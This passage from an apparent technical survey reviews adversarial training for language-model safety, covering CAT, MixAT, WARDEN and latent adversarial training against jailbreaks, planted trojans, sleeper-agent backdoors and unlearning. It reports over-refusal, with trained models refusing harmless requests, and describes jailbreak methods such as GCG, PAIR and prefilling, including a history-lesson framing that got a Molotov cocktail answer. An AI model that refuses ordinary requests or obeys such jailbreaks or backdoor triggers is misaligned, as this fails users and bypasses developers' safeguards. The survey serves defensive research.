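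The strength of the attack may matter as well. The trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved requires an attack large enough to reverse the weak features, but small embedding perturbations may leave all the useful features usable. Weak perturbations also helped the image classifiers that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues trained with borrowed hidden gradients. Whether adversarial training raises or lowers clean accuracy therefore seems to depend less on whether the data are text or images than on the amount of data and the strength of the attack, although none of these experiments isolates the cause.

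Some of the benefit may not require an attack. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a report on a competition entry in logical reasoning, compares FreeLB with a penalty that takes less computation. The penalty is meant to keep predictions consistent and uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Both versions reached the same ranking score, 57.53, and the developers dropped FreeLB from their larger model to save training time.

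### Continuous adversarial training

In chatbots, the purpose of embedding attacks is safety. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, and continuous adversarial training (CAT), the main method of Xhonneux and colleagues, uses embedding attacks as a cheap substitute for jailbreaks. Each training example consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a safe answer $y$. The attack is targeted: PGD looks for the perturbation $\delta$ of the embeddings that makes $\hat y$ most likely. Training then lowers the average of

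$$-\tfrac12\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\tfrac12\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log p_\theta(v\mid u).$$

The first term, the *toward* loss, makes the safe answer more likely under attack. The second, the *away* loss, makes the harmful answer less likely. The third, the utility loss, is computed on ordinary requests $u$ with good answers $v$, without an attack. In these experiments the safe answer was always "Sorry, I can't do that", and there were seven ordinary examples for each harmful one.

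The away loss has no lower limit. Reducing the probability of a harmful answer from one in a thousand to one in a million has little practical benefit, but it lowers the logarithm by 6.9, as much as reducing the probability from certainty to one in a thousand. In early trials the away loss tended to dominate, and models trained with a very strong away loss stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cut-off for both the toward and the away loss, beyond which further improvement barely changes the loss.

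Their second method, CAPO, does without utility data. It adapts a technique for training models on pairs of better and worse answers, and compares the current model with the original one, $p_0$:

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}.$$

Suppose the original model, without an attack, assigns the safe answer twice the probability of the harmful one. With $\beta = 0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2, so the loss is lowest when the ratio under attack is $2e^2$, or about 15 to 1. A higher ratio raises the loss again. This penalty limits how far the model moves from the original, and Xhonneux and colleagues rely on it to prevent a collapse into refusing everything.

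The paper reports 299 times fewer passes than R2D2, but that figure is for CAPO. By the paper's counts, a full R2D2 run takes about 166 million passes and a CAT run takes 234,000, which is about 700 times fewer.

The table shows their main results. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10. "Harmless" is the share of 40 simple requests, such as "Tell me a story", that the model answered. The last three columns show attack success rates. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

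| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65% | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B | Original | 38.9 | 5.76 | 100% | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 38.3 | 4.64 | 100% | 5% | 5% | 15% |
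| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 37.5 | 4.58 | 100% | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100% | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100% | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 43.2 | 6.27 | 97.5% | 42.5% | 10% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 43.0 | 6.04 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100% | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 56.7 | 5.51 | 99% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
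| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

(The original table labels the Zephyr CAT row as CAPO, but the text describes it as CAT. The text also gives R2D2's PAIR figure as 40%.)

Training against attacks on embeddings clearly also made models more robust to GCG, which attacks tokens. The embedding attacks were essential for this. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma without attacks, using the loss CAPO is based on, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, or one of the 40 requests on which they tested each attack.

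Protection against PAIR was much less reliable. CAT made no difference on Phi-3-Mini and little on Mistral, perhaps because PAIR rewords the whole request and so changes the input much more than the training perturbations do. CAPO stopped all three attacks on Phi-3-Mini, but a fourth attack, which fills the prompt with 64 examples of compliant answers, succeeded in 17.5% of cases.

How much clean performance drops depends on how one measures it. MMLU scores fell by at most four points, but evaluators usually run this test without the chat template, the special formatting that marks a user's message in a chatbot. A model can therefore refuse most requests in chat and still score well. The R2D2 model had the highest MMLU score among the Zephyr models, yet in chat it refused to tell a story. It had also learned to refuse based partly on the phrasing of its training requests. It refused "Tell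 me how to build a bomb" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please".

CAT reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Xhonneux and colleagues asked the models 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format. R2D2's model refused 308 and the Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none. Phi-3-Mini refused 20 questions after training with CAT and two after training with CAPO.

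### Mixing continuous and discrete attacks

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) retested CAT with more attacks. For 70% of requests, at least one attack still succeeded against the Zephyr model trained with CAT. Most of the successes came from attacks that rephrase the request, such as PAIR and PAP, which uses a fixed set of persuasion strategies.

Their method moves the starting point of the embedding attack. In some training batches it first paraphrases the harmful request with PAP and then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase. In the others it perturbs the plain request, as CAT does. The set of possible attacks on a request $x$ thus includes

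$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\},$$

where $R(x)$ is the set of paraphrases. Paraphrasing covers the long distance to a differently worded request, and the continuous attack searches the space around it.

For comparison, Dékány and colleagues trained one model on paraphrases alone and another, DualAT, on a mixture of unperturbed paraphrases and perturbed plain requests. The table shows their results for Zephyr. XSTest consists of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so a model that answers few of them is refusing too many harmless requests.

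| Training | XSTest answered | PAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.8% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 33.6% | 65% | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| CAT | 50.8% | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 70% |
| Paraphrases only | 94.0% | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 77.5% |
| DualAT | 47.2% | 2.5% | 15% | 10% | 22.5% |
| MixAT | 74.0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15% |
| MixAT with GCG samples | 56.4% | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

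CAT protected well against GCG and poorly against paraphrases, while training on paraphrases alone did the reverse, so small embedding perturbations do not replace changes of wording. Most of the extra robustness came from combining the two kinds of training. Perturbing the paraphrases lowered the last figure only from 22.5% with DualAT to 15% with MixAT, but it raised by 27 percentage points the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered.

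The advantage was less clear on Llama 3 8B, where MixAT was more robust than CAT but had worse clean performance. MixAT reduced PAIR's success rate to 2.5%, compared with 70% for CAT. However, it answered only 40% of the XSTest prompts, while CAT answered 48.4% and the original model 98%. Its MT-Bench score was also about one point lower than CAT's on the ten-point scale.

The retest also shows how much these figures depend on the evaluators. PAIR succeeded against R2D2's model in 60% of cases in the table by Xhonneux and colleagues, but in only 7.5% in the retest. Against the Zephyr model trained with CAT, its success rate was higher in the retest, at 42.5% compared with 10%.

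### An analysis based on in-context learning

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, try to explain why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks on text. They study a far simpler system than an LLM. Its prompt is a list of $N$ examples, each a vector $x_i$ with a number $y_i = w^\top x_i$, followed by a new vector whose number the model must predict. The rule $w$ differs from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer it from the examples, which is called in-context learning. The model is a single attention layer without the usual nonlinearity. An embedding matrix $W$ first multiplies every $x_i$, much as a lookup turns tokens into vectors.

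During training, an attack shifts the embedding of each example by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, a different attack shifts the last $M$ of the original vectors by up to $\rho$, as a stand-in for a jailbreak suffix. To get an exact solution, Fu and Wang minimise an upper bound on the adversarial loss and assume a particular starting point for the weights. They also assume that the embeddings have no more dimensions than the original vectors. They then prove that the trained model's error under the test attack is at most

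$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. For fixed singular values, a larger training budget $\epsilon$ lowers the bound, even though the training attack perturbs embeddings and the test attack perturbs inputs.

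This bound explains less than Fu and Wang suggest. The singular values are those of the trained matrix, so they may change with $\epsilon$. The constant term does not shrink, and in the proof it equals the average square of the correct answer, which is larger than the error of a model that always predicts zero. With the matrix held fixed, a very large $\epsilon$ pushes the trained model's predictions towards zero. The bound is therefore compatible with robustness that comes from ignoring the prompt, like that of a chatbot that refuses every request.

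The fraction also suggests a way to improve training. Take $\epsilon = 1$ and ignore the factor with $M$ and $\rho$. Singular values of 3 and 1 give $(81+1)/(1+1) = 41$, while 2 and 2, with the same mean, give $(16+16)/(16+1) \approx 1.9$. Very unequal stretching makes the bound much worse. Fu and Wang's method, ER-CAT, therefore adds the penalty

$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

to the loss of CAT, where $\bar\sigma$ is the mean singular value.

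They tested it on six chatbots. The win rate below is the share of answers that a judging model rated above those of an older reference model, corrected for length.

| Model | Win rate: original | Win rate: CAT | Win rate: ER-CAT | GCG success: CAT | GCG success: ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
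| Llama 2 7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% | 18.0% | 16.0% |

CAT lowered the win rate on every model, by 14 to 75 points. These losses are far larger than one would expect from the MMLU scores in the original CAT experiments, even though Fu and Wang relaxed CAT's cut-offs to preserve more utility. The training settings differ, but multiple-choice tests evidently miss much of the damage to open-ended answers.

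ER-CAT helped on some models. It kept far more of Vicuna's clean performance, although PAIR's success rate rose from 7.8% to 16%, and it made Llama 2 more robust with a loss of two points. On Llama 3.1 it lost 16 points of win rate with no consistent gain in robustness. The penalty may not explain the improvements, because Fu and Wang also cut the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT, which alone could preserve clean performance. Varying $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect, which they attribute to how their optimiser rescales gradients.

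### Giving hard examples more weight

A method from May 2026 leaves the attack unchanged and alters how training combines the losses. CAT, CAPO and MixAT average the adversarial loss over all harmful requests in a batch, so a few requests on which the model is still very vulnerable can disappear among many easy ones. WARDEN, which Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) present in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, instead minimises the worst weighted average, where the weights may differ from equal ones by at most a KL divergence of $r$. This leads to the formula

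$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\lambda r+\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i/\tau}\Big),\qquad \tau=\lambda+\kappa,$$

where $L_i$ is the adversarial loss on request $i$ and $\kappa$ is a small constant for numerical stability.

A smaller $\tau$ gives more weight to the hardest requests. Suppose four requests have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. An ordinary average gives each request 25% of the weight. The request with a loss of 5 gets 33% when $\tau = 10$ and 95% when $\tau = 1$. The version of WARDEN shown below solves for the best $\lambda$ at every update. The success rates are averages over direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG.

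| Model and base method | Attack success: base | Attack success: WARDEN | Harmless answered: base | Harmless answered: WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAPO | 0% | 0.1% | 85% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 10.0% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 7.5% | 6.3% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 10.6% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
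| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |

The best result is for CAPO on Mistral, where the success rate fell by more than half and MMLU rose slightly. On Zephyr, however, the model refused more than half of the simple harmless requests, so at least part of its robustness came from over-refusal. Another version of WARDEN, which learns $\lambda$ along with the model's weights, stopped every attack on Llama 3 when added to CAT, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 100% to 65%.

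The result also depends on how $\lambda$ is set during training. On Mistral with CAPO, the average success rate was 53.6% with a fixed $\lambda$ of 5, which is worse than without reweighting. Too large a radius $r$ also reduced robustness, probably because training concentrated on very few requests.

The gains for CAT are small and come against attacks it already resisted fairly well. Zhang and colleagues did not test WARDEN against PAIR or PAP, the kind of rewriting attack that succeeded most often against CAT in the MixAT experiments. Reweighting cannot add new phrasings to the training data, so there is little reason to expect it to fix this weakness.

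## Perturbing hidden layers in language models

Continuous adversarial training protected chatbots poorly against reworded requests, because a small perturbation of one request's embeddings does not reach the embeddings of a different wording. In a deeper layer, where the model has combined the words into a representation of what the user wants, two wordings of the same request may be much closer together, and one perturbation might cover both. The same reasoning applies to failures with unknown triggers, which are the main reason AI safety researchers proposed latent adversarial training (LAT).

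### The argument from unforeseen failures

Developers usually look for inputs that make a model fail and then train on them. This helps only with the failures they find. A *trojan*, or backdoor, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be any phrase, so a model can pass every ordinary test with the trojan intact.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed training a model against an adversary that searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably. Such inputs may be too hard to find, so he relaxed the task by letting the adversary describe a possible input instead of producing one. Hubinger (2019) took up this idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* because he was concerned about models that do well throughout training but still behave unacceptably on some input once in use.

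Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the search into the hidden layers. A simple search program, the "Surgeon", edits the model's activations during training, and the model learns to do well despite the edits. His example is a model that misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem, such as the prime factors of a very large number. Anyone searching through inputs for this failure would have to solve the problem first. But the model must check the solution somewhere, and the result of the check may be a single on/off value in a hidden layer, which the Surgeon could change without solving the problem.

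The edits need limits, because an edit to the final layer can force the model to write any word, and no training can prevent that. Jermyn wanted to exclude the last few layers, restrict the size of each edit, and let the Surgeon change perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer. A commenter on his post objected that a limit on each edit could prevent the attack from flipping the switch. Suppose the switch is an activation that is 0 without the factors and 10 with them, and the model misbehaves above 5. An attack that can change each activation by at most 1 cannot flip it directly. It would have to find small changes in earlier layers that add up to the right signal, which may be as hard as finding the factors. The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the perturbation instead (as an $\ell_2$ bound does), so that the attack could make one large change or many small ones.

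Another commenter asked why training would remove the switch instead of hiding it where the Surgeon cannot find it. The model would then pass its training attacks with the failure still present, much as a network with gradient masking does. Jermyn agreed that training pushes the model to hide the switch, but hoped that real robustness would be easier to learn. He also thought that LAT could not repair a model that had already learned robust deception, so training would have to include LAT from the start.

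### Held-out attacks and planted trojans

Casper and colleagues tested the argument on an image classifier, a text classifier and a chatbot. They first planted trojans in each model by fine-tuning it on poisoned data. Then they fine-tuned it on clean data with one of three kinds of perturbation: adversarial perturbations of the input (or of the embeddings, for text), adversarial perturbations of a hidden layer, or random noise of the same size at that layer. This second round of fine-tuning included no trojan triggers and no examples from the attacks they used for testing.

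For each method, they ran several budgets and saved the model at several points during training. This gave a set of models per method with different combinations of clean and robust performance, and they compared the methods by the area under each set's Pareto frontier.

The image classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four of its eight trojans were triggered by a small patch of pixels, and the other four by a natural feature that already occurred in some images. Fine-tuning on clean data lasted one pass through the training set. The robustness tests used 18 published attacks and left out PGD and the fast gradient sign method because they resemble the training attacks too closely. All the models on the frontiers were trained with LAT.

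The text classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, had to recognise passages in which a person gets hurt. Each of its eight trojans was a specific mislabelled sentence that occurred 250 times in the poisoned data. One, labelled "injurious", described a robot doctor healing a patient. LAT perturbed layer 3 of 24. Performance was the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen injurious text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. LAT did best in the middle of the frontier, where clean and robust performance are most balanced, but it did not make up the whole frontier here.

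For the chatbot, Casper and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat and applied LAT at layer 4 of 32. They first fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable answers to imitate one trained on unfiltered web text. Its trojans were keywords such as "alpha" and "bravo", each followed by a nonsense sentence. They then fine-tuned it further on desirable answers alone and measured how much the loss had risen on undesirable answers and on the nonsense sentences. A higher loss means the model is less likely to produce the text. They ran the experiment twice, once with Anthropic's data of preferred and rejected answers and once with BeaverTails, a set of answers labelled harmless or harmful.

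| Model | Test | LAT compared with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18 held-out attacks | 68% greater gain in area |
| ResNet-50 | Trojans triggered by a patch | 68% greater gain in area |
| ResNet-50 | Trojans triggered by a natural feature | 1.5% greater gain in area |
| DeBERTa | Attacks written by people | 1.1% greater gain in area |
| DeBERTa | Trojans | 1.0% greater gain in area |
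| Llama 2, Anthropic data | Rejected answers | No clear difference |
| Llama 2, Anthropic data | Trojans | LAT better |
| Llama 2, BeaverTails | Harmful answers | LAT better |
| Llama 2, BeaverTails | Trojans | Adversarial training better |

The percentages compare gains, not accuracies. If adversarial training had enlarged the area by 10 units, a 68% greater gain would be 16.8 units. Input-space training left most models less robust to the held-out attacks than they were before fine-tuning, although some improved. These poor results may partly explain why the two 68% figures look large.

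The choice of layer in the ResNet also limits what can be concluded from the image result. LAT perturbed the activations after the last residual block, which are followed only by average pooling and one linear layer. In a linear layer, the worst perturbation reduces the right class's lead over another class in proportion to the perturbation budget, so training against it mainly requires a wider margin between the classes in the final features. Park and Lee had found no robustness to AutoAttack when, in single-step training, they perturbed the input and only the later layers of a network. The ResNet may therefore resist unusual attacks and lose its trojans without being robust to small pixel changes, the kind of robustness RobustBench measures.

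For the chatbot's harmful answers, LAT had a clear advantage only on BeaverTails. On the Anthropic data, the loss on preferred and rejected answers rose and fell together under every method, probably because the two kinds of answer are similar. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and a higher loss on a fixed set of harmful answers does not show that the model would resist them.

### Entrenched trojans

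Both chatbot experiments used the same eight trojans, but LAT removed them better with one set of fine-tuning data, while embedding attacks worked better with the other, BeaverTails. Casper and colleagues call BeaverTails the only case in which adversarial training beat LAT overall. But it is one of only two experiments on chatbot trojans, so their results give little basis for predicting which method would work better on a third data set.

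In some runs, fine-tuning on data without any trojans made the chatbot more likely to produce the trojans' nonsense sentences. This happened with embedding attacks, latent attacks and random noise, for certain settings and stopping times. Since random noise involves no adversarial search, the effect doesn't depend on one. Plain fine-tuning may have the same effect, but these runs don't test this because all three methods add perturbations.

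Other researchers had already found a similar result in "sleeper agents", language models they had trained to behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training sometimes strengthened this backdoor. A developer who applies LAT against unknown trojans can't check whether it has removed or entrenched them without knowing the triggers.

### Choosing a layer and a budget

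Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by testing different layers for high clean and robust performance. For DeBERTa, they set the perturbation budget to a fixed proportion of the size of the activations so that the layers were comparable. Most early layers did fairly well, and layer 3 did best on average over three runs.

This sweep used the same robustness test as the comparison between LAT and embedding attacks. Embedding attacks have no layer to choose, so the comparison sets the best of many versions of LAT against a method with fewer options. This selection could easily produce an advantage of about 1%. The 68% gains on images are harder to explain this way.

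LAT is also difficult to use against unforeseen failures, because selecting a layer by its robustness requires examples of those failures, which a developer does not have. The developer would have to use a rule of thumb from other models, such as choosing an early layer in a transformer. Casper and colleagues describe LAT as "less predictable" than adversarial training and say it takes more effort to configure. They also found no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation.

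### Targeted latent attacks

In the experiments so far, the latent attack was untargeted and only raised the loss on good answers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, direct it towards a particular kind of bad behaviour. They build on evidence that fine-tuning tends to suppress a model's harmful abilities without removing them. If an attack brings such an ability back during training, the training might remove it more thoroughly.

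Each training example for the jailbreak experiments consists of a harmful request $x$, a refusal $c$ and a harmful answer $r$. Let $P(\cdot \mid x, \delta)$ be the probability that the model assigns to an answer when the attack adds $\delta$ to the hidden activations. The attack solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\; -\log P(r\mid x,\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-P(c\mid x,\delta)\big),$$

which makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely. With this perturbation in place, training updates the weights to lower

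$$-\log P(c\mid x,\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-P(r\mid x,\delta)\big)\;+\;L_{\text{benign}}.$$

The first two terms are the attack's loss with the answers swapped. The second term can't fall below zero, unlike the away loss in continuous adversarial training. Once the harmful answer is unlikely, making it even less likely barely reduces this term. For example, cutting the answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the term by only about 0.001.

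$L_{\text{benign}}$ is computed on retain data, here ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset, with no attack applied. For Llama 2, it was the usual fine-tuning loss on the dataset's answers. For Llama 3, it was the KL divergence between the original and new models' outputs, which generally preserved clean performance better. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that training a model to copy the dataset's answers can make it worse if its own answers are better.

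The attack perturbs the residual stream in several layers at once, each with its own budget, because this typically worked better than perturbing a single layer. Four evenly spaced layers were chosen after some experimentation; for jailbreaks, these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of 32. Jermyn had warned against attacks so close to the output, but this attack perturbs only the token positions of the request, not the answer's. The perturbation at layer 30 can therefore influence most of the answer only through the attention heads in the remaining layers.

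### Results on jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues compared three versions of their training. The first, refusal training, used the loss above without any perturbation. The second added embedding attacks like those of Xhonneux and colleagues, and the third added both embedding and latent attacks. They compared the third version with refusal training on Llama 3 8B.

The figures are averages over three training runs. The harmless requests imitate the style of the harmful ones, so they test for over-refusal. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. AutoPrompt, like GCG, searches for a string of tokens. The many-shot attack combines GCG with a long list of compliant answers.

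| Llama 3 8B | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 8.39 | 8.36 | 8.29 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Direct requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
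| Many-shot | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The fully trained model was more robust than the original to every attack, and it lost 2.5 points on MMLU and very little on the other two measures of clean performance. However, much of the improvement came from the training data. Refusal training alone accounts for 35 of the 42 points by which the success rate of prefilling fell, and 16 of the 19 for GCG. The clear exception is PAIR, whose success rate rose after refusal training and fell only when the training included attacks.

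These results do not show whether the latent attacks were necessary, since the table includes no model trained with embedding attacks alone. For Llama 2, where such a model exists, embedding attacks had already reduced every attack success rate to 4.3% or less, so latent attacks could lower any of them by only a few points. Sheshadri and colleagues report that adding latent attacks gave the best average robustness. The share of harmless requests that the model answered rose from 94.4% to 96.2%, but its MT-Bench score fell from 6.22 to 5.86, compared with 6.33 for the original Llama 2.

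The room for improvement depends on the grader, a language model that decides whether an attack has succeeded. The figures above come from a grader called StrongReject. PAIR's success rate against the Llama 2 model trained on embedding attacks was 3.0% with StrongReject but 17.7% with HarmBench's grader. Against the original Llama 3, the rates were 8.9% and 54.0%. The ranking of the methods was broadly the same with both graders. Even StrongReject's figures may be too high, because a manual check suggested that in some cases most of the recorded successes were false positives.

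To isolate the effect of targeting, Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama 3 against untargeted attacks, which made refusals less likely without aiming for a harmful answer. This reduced clean performance less than targeted training did. The resulting model was about as robust as the targeted one, or slightly less so, against most attacks, but much less robust against prefilling and GCG. One plausible reason is that GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model begin a compliant answer, and prefilling inserts that beginning directly. A latent attack aimed at a harmful answer puts the model in a similar state during training, while an attack that only prevents a refusal may produce any other text.

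For jailbreaks, the evidence therefore best supports the conclusion that most of the improvement came from the data and that targeting helped against some attacks. The evidence that perturbing hidden layers works better than perturbing embeddings is much weaker. A more informative comparison would have included a model trained with latent attacks alone and one trained with random noise in the hidden layers, as in the experiments of Casper and colleagues.

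LAT needs far less computation than R2D2, the method that trains on GCG suffixes. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many forward and backward passes as refusal training, while the versions with embedding attacks needed nine times as many, whether or not they also used latent attacks. For Llama 2, the version with latent attacks did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure. People could still jailbreak the Llama 3 version by hand, for example with a prompt that mentioned a history lesson about Molotov cocktails and then asked how to make one.

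### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

The backdoor experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues give stronger evidence that the latent attack itself helps, because they compared training with and without it on the same data. They used five language models from a public competition, each of which answers harmful requests if the prompt contains a secret keyword. The training data consisted of pairs of harmless and harmful answers and did not include the keyword.

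The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another and compares its preferences with those of the original model. With LAT, the perturbation first makes the model prefer the harmful answer, and DPO then trains it to prefer the harmless one despite the perturbation. A separate reward model gave safer answers higher scores. The table shows the scores for four of the five models on prompts that contain the trigger. For the last column, the training prompts also contained approximate triggers that a team in the competition had reconstructed.

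| Trigger | Original | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT and approximate triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 3.75 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 2.97 |

DPO alone left every score negative, and on the fifth model it strengthened the backdoor. Adding LAT raised all the scores substantially, even though the training algorithm had no access to the trigger. Both versions used the same answers for the same number of steps, so more data cannot explain the difference. An embedding attack might have worked as well, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not try one here.

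The backdoors still had some effect after LAT. On prompts without the trigger, the ILoveAppleJuice model with LAT scored 3.95, so the trigger lowered its score by almost four points. For SpyL4bb, the difference was about one point.

LAT reduced clean performance only slightly, lowering MMLU scores by one point or less in nine of the ten comparisons with DPO. In the tenth, with approximate triggers for GlobalWarmingIsReal!, the score fell from 46.4% to 44.1%, although Sheshadri and colleagues describe the loss as less than one point in every comparison.

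Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that latent adversarial training (LAT) solves the problem of sleeper agents. This claim is too strong, because their training data included the kind of behaviour that the backdoor triggered. The secret keyword made the model give harmful answers, and the latent attack was designed to elicit harmful answers too. The trojans of Casper and colleagues produced nonsense sentences unrelated to the later training data, and LAT did not reliably remove them. Targeted LAT can evidently weaken a backdoor with an unknown trigger if the developer has a rough idea of what the backdoor does. If its effect is also unknown, the developer has no target and would have to go back to untargeted attacks.

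### Unlearning

Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT to make models forget. The latent attack raises the probability that the model assigns to a text it should forget, and training then lowers that probability with the attack still applied. One experiment removed knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama 2. Its baseline trained the model away from the original text and towards a version of the books with generic names.

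Adding LAT lowered the model's familiarity with the books in several tests designed to bring the knowledge back. Familiarity fell from 3.8% to 1.2% when the questions were in Spanish, from 6.6% to 3.4% with jailbreak prompts, and from 11.6% to 3.9% when the prompt included a summary of the books. MMLU accuracy also fell, from 45.6% to 43.9%. The original model scored 46.7%.

In a variant of this experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues scaled the budget to allow larger perturbations in directions where activations naturally vary more, and trained only a small set of added weights. LAT now scored higher than the baseline on MMLU, at 44.0% compared with 43.2%, but its advantage in forgetting almost disappeared. Familiarity was 5.0% with LAT and 5.2% with the baseline for jailbreak prompts, and 11.9% and 13.0% for summaries. Because the budget and the trained weights changed together, either could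 be the reason.

In a final experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to two methods for making Zephyr 7B unlearn knowledge that could help someone build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The first method, gradient ascent, trains the model to predict dangerous texts badly. The second, RMU, pushes the model's activations on those texts towards a random vector, and LAT perturbed the activations just before the layer where this happens.

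With both methods, the model forgot more when LAT was added. After gradient ascent, for example, it answered 37.4% of multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology correctly without LAT and 26.9% with it. Guessing gives 25%, and the original model scored 62.5%. To test whether the knowledge was really gone, Sheshadri and colleagues then trained each model for up to 20 steps on two examples from the forgotten material and recorded its best score. The AGIEval scores in the table measure general ability before this retraining.

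| Training | AGIEval | Biology after retraining | Cyber after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 30.2% | 63.0% | 42.2% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 32.1% | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| RMU | 35.8% | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| RMU with LAT | 33.7% | 43.0% | 31.0% |

The original Zephyr scored 39.5% on AGIEval and 43.2% on the cyber questions, so all four versions lost general ability. LAT reduced this loss for gradient ascent and increased it for RMU.

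Retraining on two examples could not have taught the models the biology they appeared to have forgotten, so the weights must still have contained much of it. On average, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when unlearning was done without LAT, and 59.9% when it was done with LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues hope that LAT removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour, but acknowledge that their results do not yet confirm this. The retraining test suggests that LAT makes such knowledge somewhat harder to recover than ordinary unlearning does, but leaves most of it recoverable.

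## Changing refusal and harmful representations

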